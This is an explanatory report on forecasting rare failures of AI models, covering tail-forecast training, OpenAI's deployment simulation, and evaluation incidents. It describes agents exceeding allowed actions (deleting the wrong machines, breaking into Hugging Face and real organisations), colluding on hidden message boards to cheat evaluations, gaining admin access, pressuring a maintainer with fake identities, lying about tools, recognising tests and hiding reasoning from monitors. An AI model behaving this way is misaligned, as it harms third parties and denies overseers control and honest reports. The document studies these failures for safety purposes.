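The errors went in the opposite direction when Schwarzer and Niekum scored WildChat conversations differently. With tests of 5,000 conversations and deployments of 50,000, the forecast was too high on average for four of five other scores, including reply length and a classifier's toxicity rating. They suspect that some of these scores have a natural ceiling and that the forecast line extends past it, but their further checks were inconclusive. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a forecast that was too cautious for one behaviour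 will also be too cautious for another.

### Why a better formula can't fill the gap

A better forecasting method could reduce the errors from noise and curvature, but it can't make up for requests that the test left out.

Two models could respond identically to every request in English, while one refuses every request for a scam in Welsh and the other complies with them all. If the test contains only English requests, both models get the same scores. Any method that uses only those scores, whether a straight line, a more flexible curve or a neural network, must then give both models the same forecast, which will be wrong for at least one of them. A developer could raise every forecast to be safe, but the test results don't indicate how much to raise them, and the model that refuses would look more dangerous than it is.

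Experience with other models could help a little. If past forecasts have usually been ten times too low, a developer can multiply the next one by ten. This corrects the average error, but the developer still can't tell from the test scores whether a particular model has a hidden weakness, unless its scores on common requests carry information about rare ones. For example, a model that is easy to trick in French and German may well be easy to trick in Welsh, and a developer who knew this could adjust the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore limit their claim to cases where results on common requests provide little information about rare ones.

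A developer also can't solve the problem by showing that its test requests closely resemble real ones overall. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sets of requests can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases. For example, a new and dangerous kind of request that appears about twice in every billion has almost no effect on the averages, but it can change the worst case.

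The obvious remedy is to find the missing kinds of request and add them to the test. Finding them takes imagination and knowledge of how people use the model rather than statistics. Importance sampling can then measure them with fewer test runs. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, for instance if the agent being tested can affect real systems.

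### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They start with a large set of requests and repeatedly split it at random into a small test and a large deployment. At each step, they fit a line to the test scores, measure how badly the line predicts the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They hope that after enough steps, a small test of new requests will give an accurate forecast.

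A model can become more predictable by becoming worse, since a model that always fails is easy to forecast. In an early experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the model's highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers then restricted training to adjustments that lower a request's risk score. The restriction doesn't guarantee that every request becomes safer, because an adjustment that helps with one can affect others. They therefore also measured the risk directly.

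They built two settings to make the original forecast fail, and tried the method in both. In one, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the requests were specially optimised attacks, so a test of 44 requests usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. In the other, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of them.

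| Method | Reduction in squared error, password game | Reduction in squared error, grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for predictable failure | About 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk or improve performance | Less than 6-fold | 15-fold |

Squared errors make the improvement look bigger than it is. A 60-fold reduction in squared error means a typical error became about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction means about four times smaller. In the password game, the new training clearly reduced forecast error much more than ordinary safety training did, and it lowered the highest probability of a leak by about as much. On the grid, it was no better at first. Correcting the forecasts with data from the training grids then raised the improvement to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

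The method was harder to get working on real prompts. The first attempts with the toxic WildChat prompts produced more accurate forecasts but ruined the models, which mostly replied to ordinary requests with strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence for the method. They later used a version designed to change the model as little as possible. This version cut the squared error on WildChat to about a third, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

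Training a model against a test can also teach it to pass the test without becoming safer. In the password game, the score depended only on the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from both the original and retrained versions of a larger model, using a harder version of the game. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The retrained model never leaked it. This is good evidence that, at least in this game, the training hadn't just moved the leaks to later in the reply.

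It's much less certain that the approach would help with a leading model. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, and scored the language models on a single token. A frontier developer would care about whole answers or hours of work by an agent, where each score would take far more computation to measure. The developer would also have to repeat its other safety tests after the training, since even a small change to the model could affect earlier results.

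The method also needs examples of the rare requests during training. The researchers always tested it on new passwords, grids or prompts of kinds the model had trained on. When they drew the tests from the mildest attacks and the deployments from stronger ones, training still improved the forecast about 59-fold, but the training had included samples of the stronger attacks. A developer with such samples could measure the failures directly, so the training would mainly save effort on later tests of the same kinds of request. These results give no reason to expect an accurate forecast for an attack that nobody has thought of.

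## How well does past traffic predict a new model's behaviour?

Before release, a developer can give a new model the requests that people sent to earlier ones and count the bad replies, so it doesn't have to imagine every kind of request itself. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) compared forecasts made this way with how OpenAI's models behaved in real use.

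The forecasts concern misbehaviour, such as lying about finished work or writing hateful content, and not dangerous capabilities.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
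4. The developer adds anything important to its list and fixes the instructions for its graders, which are AI models that label each reply. The share of replies they flag is the predicted rate for each kind of misbehaviour, which the developer can publish.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the real rates with the predicted ones.

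The fifth step is unusual. A forecast of 20 bad replies in 100,000 can turn out to be wrong about ordinary use, but a score on a set of hard prompts can't, because it isn't a prediction about ordinary use.

The new model writes only one reply per simulated conversation, so the earlier replies all come from the old model and the user never reacts to the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

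### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four models that reason before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

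The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results. They compared the method with two simpler ones. The first was to use OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, real ones that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used for launch decisions. The second was to assume that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

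They also preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they put them on public record along with the tests they would use:

- Deployment simulation predicts rates better than the assumption that nothing changes.
- It predicts rates better than the challenging prompts.
- GPT-5.4's real conversations contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or higher.

### Better than the challenging prompts

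A developer mostly wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. In the 13 cases that the challenging prompts also covered, deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%). Across all the tracked categories, simulation was correct for 84% of such changes.

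The lead is clear, but it comes from only 13 cases, nine of them retrospective. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so their scores could not be used to predict the direction of change. Harder prompts might have avoided those misses. When smaller changes are included, the lead shrinks to 20 correct predictions out of 27 for past traffic, against 16 for the challenging prompts.

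Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. Scores on the challenging prompts aren't rates, so the researchers converted them using the relationship between scores and real rates for the three earlier models. Simulation's forecasts were closer to the real rates than the converted scores were in six of nine categories.

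Whether this confirms the second hypothesis depends on which forecasts are used. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. After seeing the results, the researchers found mistakes in the figures for both rival methods, and correcting them made both methods stronger.

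The table gives each comparison's p-value, which is roughly how often luck would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation if neither method were better.

| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Simulation against "nothing changes" | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved after release, before the team saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
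| With the rivals' figures corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues write that the p-value of 0.047, though it would normally count as significant, isn't confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The forecasts from before release, which are the kind a developer would have when deciding whether to release a model, didn't convincingly beat the challenging prompts. The paper is open about all this, but OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts simply as pre-registered.

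### Why "nothing changes" is hard to beat

The first hypothesis failed in all three versions. In the final version, simulation predicted 11 of 20 categories more accurately than the assumption that nothing changes, but its average score was slightly worse.

Assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the old one works well when the two are alike, because the error equals the change in the rate. Suppose the old model misbehaves 50 times in 100,000 replies and the new one 55 times. The assumption is off by only 10%, while a simulation that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 would predict about 37 or 83. If the new model misbehaves 200 times instead, the assumption is off by a factor of four, while the simulation may still be off by a factor of only 1.5.

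GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories. Where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation had the smaller error in only three of nine categories. Where the rate changed more, it won eight of 11. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
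| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Developers need this kind of warning, and a forecast that assumes no change cannot give it. But the simulation also wrongly predicted that made-up facts would halve, when they became more common.

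The overall verdict depends heavily on how the researchers combined the categories. For each one, they measured how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. If the graders flagged *K* replies out of *N*, a forecast *p* scored

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*

and lower scores were better. Large misses on common misbehaviours therefore count for much more than equally large misses, in proportion, on rare ones. The simulation lost about as much on made-up facts as it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. With so much depending on three categories, the result is weak evidence that either method is better overall.

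The strong results for large changes are also harder to use before release, because a developer doesn't yet know which rates will change a lot. It can't trust the simulation only for those rates, so it will get false alarms along with correct warnings.

### The biggest miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Over ten million replies, that is about 3,500 cases instead of 170. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong, so a developer relying on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it had tripled.

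A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't work like the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4 itself. Any gap between that simulation and GPT-5.4's real rate must come mainly from the test environment, since the mix of conversations is the same. The gap between the two simulations comes from the change in conversations. The two errors multiply:

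forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate in second simulation) × (rate in second simulation ÷ real rate)

Suppose the real rate is 40, the second simulation gives 20, and the original forecast was 30. The test environment halved the rate and the older conversations then raised it by half, so the forecast was only 25% too low. A forecast can therefore be fairly accurate because two larger errors partly cancel.

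Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the real product's. They have since fixed this mismatch.

That is encouraging, since a developer can repair its software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But these models were released within months of one another and had similar abilities, so users had little reason to change what they did with them. The error from changes in use, small here, may be larger for a model that people use in new ways. The researchers also found that rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They now think they should have sampled only the most recent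 conversations.

### Finding misbehaviour nobody had listed

The third hypothesis was that the list of 20 categories had not missed any kind of misaligned behaviour. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The researchers chose their threshold so that the sample would be large enough. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in 700,000, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times, which would be difficult for an automated search through 700,000 conversations.

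The best evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking, the only important new misalignment the team knew of in these deployments, in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release. Calculator hacking was relatively common, so finding it is limited evidence that the audit would catch misalignment that is rarer or better hidden.

### Do models recognise the simulation?

Earlier experiments found that models can often recognise constructed tests. Old conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote them. To check this, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9–100% of the traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

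The traditional tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file with a name like "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 wrongly classified as tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it. They found such signs in 62–76% of runs on two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, and in 0.12% of real conversations. The model explicitly wrote that it was in an alignment test in 1.2–26.8% of those test runs, and in 0.018% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

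This is probably the method's clearest advantage over traditional tests, but it doesn't guarantee that the model behaves naturally in the cases that matter most. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant wrote that in both real and simulated use, tool errors and other surprises, such as a file changing unexpectedly, can make a model suspect it is being tested. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misbehaviour. The model could therefore suspect a test more often in those conversations, even if it rarely does on average.

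### Simulating agents

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and websites as they were at the time. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model simulate each tool's response.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. The second model could look at the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and live services that it could read but not change. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated run side by side and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

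The judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might be more accurate. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged simulated runs of itself and mistook them for real ones 42% of the time. A tool result can also be convincing but wrong. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes the same limit in the digital bank Nubank's simulations of its customer-service agents. The simulations caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers, but because responses from the tools that change records were invented, the bank couldn't test what the agents' actions would do to its real systems.

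OpenAI has since used the method on its own agents. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. These were actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored the model's real use inside the company, it saw increases similar in size to those it had predicted. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those.

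The forecast was useful, but OpenAI released the model because it considered the absolute rate low. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, many of OpenAI's observations of the model's overreach came from deployment simulation.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and it reports in Astra's system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI also cautions that these results are better evidence of how the models behave in internal use than with customers.

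### Has OpenAI kept checking its forecasts?

The main attraction of deployment simulation is that anyone with the data can check the forecasts after release. But according to OpenAI's July system card, the company couldn't fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates because it had since changed its simulation too much. OpenAI promised to make such comparisons a priority in future cards.

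It did check the new simulation by having GPT-5.5 answer conversations from its own deployment. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the misaligned-behaviour errors were too large to be due to chance. This check covers only the test environment, so it doesn't show how accurate a forecast for a new model would be.

OpenAI now sensibly compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors that affect both should largely cancel. From this comparison, it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It counted a change as significant if there was less than a 10% chance of seeing one that large by luck, and didn't correct for testing many categories. With ten categories, it should expect about one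 false alarm even if nothing had changed.

### A public substitute

Outsiders usually can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used. Its contributors agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

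Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. If the real rate were 20 in 100,000, errors of those sizes would mean a forecast of about 49 or 8 from WildChat, and about 35 or 11 from private data. WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but the forecasts are too rough to settle a close decision.

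Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined where public chats fail as a substitute. About two-thirds of their WildChat conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% were just a greeting. For six kinds of misbehaviour tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That ratio comes from raw errors, which a few estimates near zero can inflate, but public chats clearly contain little of the work that agents now do.

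Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. In the July study, hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest increase for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts. The error there roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of those models in the same order. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary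 failures too. They acknowledge that their judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured other OpenAI models.

### What old conversations leave out

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At the 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day mentioned earlier, a behaviour at that rate would still occur about 12,500 times a day. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers could include more of the risky conversations and correct for this afterwards, much as in importance sampling, but only if the records contain such conversations.

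The study probably missed some harmful conversations. It used only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, which someone planning a crime may well choose, as well as business accounts, conversations with attached files, and other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models. The researchers checked their forecasts on real conversations filtered in the same way, so the reported accuracy applies to that part of ChatGPT's use.

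The same graders labelled both the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison fair, but if they miss some kind of lie in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate of lying is higher than measured.

New abilities are even harder to account for. If the old model could work for only an hour, its records contain few useful examples of week-long jobs, because people had little reason to ask for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's work from start to finish before restoring limited access.

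## What changes with growth besides the number of uses?

As a model's use grows, its users, its permissions and the other agents around it also change, and some failures happen only after such a change. A developer worried about missing rare failures can run a bigger test, for example by replaying ten million old conversations instead of one million. This gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate for conversations of that kind, but it would still miss the failures that happen only after a change.

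### New users and determined attackers

Suppose a model answers a million programming questions a day, and one answer in a million is dangerous. Its use then grows tenfold, and 1% of the new total comes from people asking which medicines they can safely take together. On those questions, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. The model now gives about 110 dangerous answers a day, up from one, and 100 of them are about medicines. A test with ten times as many programming questions would not have predicted this increase.

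Growth can also make the average use safer. If the new customers mostly want help with invoices, the failure rate might fall. The developer has to find out who the new users are and what they want, because it can't infer either from the amount of growth.

Attackers deliberately change their requests to get past a model's safeguards. If 10,000 people each make one attempt a day and one attempt in 100,000 works, somebody will succeed about every ten days. If that person posts the method online and 1,000 others copy it before the developer blocks it, the average rises to about 100 successes a day.

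If the number of attackers doubles, they find working methods twice as often and twice as many people copy each one, so the number of successes roughly quadruples. The real increase could be smaller, because developers also learn from attacks and can notice and block a popular method more easily than a secret one. A fixed team of testers who keep their findings private can't measure the effect of copying.

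### New tools and permissions

A model's mistakes can do more harm without becoming more common. If an assistant that summarizes emails misreads one in 10,000, its owner occasionally gets a wrong summary. Once the owner lets it answer emails and pay bills, the same misreading can send money to a stranger. The error rate from the original test may still be correct, but the developer can no longer use it to estimate the harm.

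New tools can also change how often a model fails. An agent that can't open a file may report the problem if it has no other tools. With a browser and a command line, it can keep looking for another way, and may find one that its user would never have allowed.

### When one failure leads to others

The expected number of failures is *n* × *p* even when failures are not independent, as long as *p* is the average failure rate under real conditions. But dependence can greatly change how the failures are distributed.

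Suppose a developer runs 1,200 agents together, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 12 agents will fail, and at least one almost certainly will. If instead a shared fault appears in one of every 100 such batches and makes every agent in that batch fail, the average is still 12 failures per batch, but 99 batches have none and one has 1,200. A tester who ran 20 batches would then have an 82% chance of seeing no failures.

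Agents can also cause one another to fail, so *p* depends on how many agents there are. In the invented example below, 1% of agents misbehave on their own, and each agent that misbehaves causes 1 in 1,000 of the agents it can reach to misbehave too. Those agents can then cause others to misbehave.

| Agents that can reach one another | Agents that misbehave on their own | Others that each one draws in, at first | Expected total |
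|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 0.25 | About 3 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.5 | About 10 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 2 | About 1,600 |

A tester who saw 10 failures among 500 agents might expect 40 among 2,000. The real total would be about 40 times that, because in the larger group each misbehaving agent draws in more than one other on average. The behaviour then spreads like an epidemic until few unaffected agents are left.

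### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how badly an assumption of independence can fail. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts. It found that about 1,200 agents had used an internal software service as an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to look for clues about how the evaluation would score them, so that they could cheat.

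About 58% of the 1,200 agents joined. If each had an independent 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, and the chance of more than 25 joining would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Many also had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. One broken task could therefore push many copies of the same model towards cheating.

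Participation in the attack among agents on the message board then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's systems. The agents still had the same tasks and were still copies of the same models, so the increase probably came mostly from what they read on the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

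One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Testing agents one at a time would therefore have understated both what they could do and how often they would misbehave.

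The 58% figure covers only the agents that found the message board, most of which had impossible tasks. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents, 700 would be 1.4% of them, and the average failure rate might have looked quite small. But 700 agents working together can do far more damage than 700 agents making isolated mistakes.

### Which assumptions failed

OpenAI relied on its agents being unable to communicate with one another without a direct connection. But the agents all installed software through the same internal service, where they could see traces of one another's activity. OpenAI had also blocked direct internet access, but flaws in that service gave the agents an indirect route to the internet. The two protections were not independent, because both relied on this service.

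OpenAI also expected its staff to recognise a serious problem and stop it. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access. It then rebuilt the service without the flaw the agents had used, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

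By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet through another flaw and set up new message boards. OpenAI had fixed one route, and rebuilding the service had deleted the old messages, but neither step changed the models, which still tended to look for other routes. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made a new board more likely.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

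### What Anthropic found in its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment.

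The earliest breaches dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months. It had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But four of the six were attempts at the same exercise and affected the same organisation, because the exercise's fictional target shared a name with a real website. Repeating that exercise would probably have caused more breaches, while thousands of runs of other exercises might have caused none. Anthropic doesn't report how often it ran this exercise, so readers can't calculate the most important rate, which is how often runs of this exercise caused a breach.

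Anthropic argues that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had false information about where they were. This reasonably explains how the attacks began, but it doesn't fully explain why Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign of improvement but cautioned that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

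### AISI's runs with live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which the institute deliberately gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. In July 2026, it ran seven models on simulated networks, 122 times in total. Across ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

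Violations occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about one in 12. Those ten runs contained 19 violating actions, an average of about one for every six runs overall. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The remaining five models had no recorded violations, but they had only 44 runs between them, which is weak evidence that they would behave better.

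Even the 21% figure can't be read as an independent rate per run, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and other material it had left online. If AISI had removed this material between runs, the count might have been lower.

The chance of misbehaviour also depends on what has already happened in a run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed the incident from a particular point. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. That rate applies only to agents that have reached the same point. But an agent that works for days has more chances to reach such a point than one that answers a single question, so a test of short tasks could miss the problem.

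### Testing at scale is a deployment

These incidents began during tests meant to inform safety decisions. Testers need about 100,000 runs to see a 1-in-10,000 failure ten times, which means causing it about ten times. If the agents can reach real systems during a test, it can do the same harm as a release.

Anthropic later found milder examples outside its cyber evaluations. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the company runs some evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, which helps it detect rare behaviour. In October 2026 it disclosed that one model had sent a made-up sighting to a police tip line for an unsolved murder. The police system classified the message as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had only minor real-world effects, but it still decided to cut off internet access for all internal evaluations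 until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

A developer that tests only the models it plans to release will also miss some of this risk. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack, and only a small number of its staff used it. But thousands of copies of a model can run at once inside a company, where they may be closer to valuable systems than a customer's agent. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found material left by earlier agents from a separate run and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service.

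Testers can reduce these risks by disconnecting their agents from the internet, though this makes the tests less realistic. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its leading models without internet access, and has built an "offline world" of stored web pages for them. Anthropic doubts that such a copy can faithfully reproduce complex research on the web. If Anthropic is right, developers will learn less from disconnected tests about how agents behave online. A developer might start with a disconnected test and add internet access gradually, monitoring each stage as closely as a release.

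### When alerts outnumber reviewers

If a monitor raises one alert per 100,000 conversations, a product with ten million conversations a day produces 100 alerts. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, two people can review them all in a working day. At a billion conversations a day, there are 10,000 alerts, and the company needs about 200 reviewers. The company could set the monitor to raise fewer alerts, but the monitor would then miss more real problems.

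Companies can also have AI models do most of the reviewing, as Anthropic does with the roughly 100,000 transcripts its system flags each week. This may be the only practical way to review so many, but the reviewing model can make mistakes too and may share the weaknesses of the agents it is checking.

Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. There were 1,300 transcripts, and many were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The team had six days at OpenAI's offices, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents and used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

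Wijk and colleagues found these agents much less reliable than human researchers. One missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make that agent's deception look more innocent. The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them, though they found no specific case of it lying.

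Better detection helps only if somebody acts on the alerts. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and its staff had already investigated an alert in June without stopping the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This is a sensible default because staff don't have to understand everything before they pause, but it will be hard to maintain if false alarms keep interrupting expensive work.

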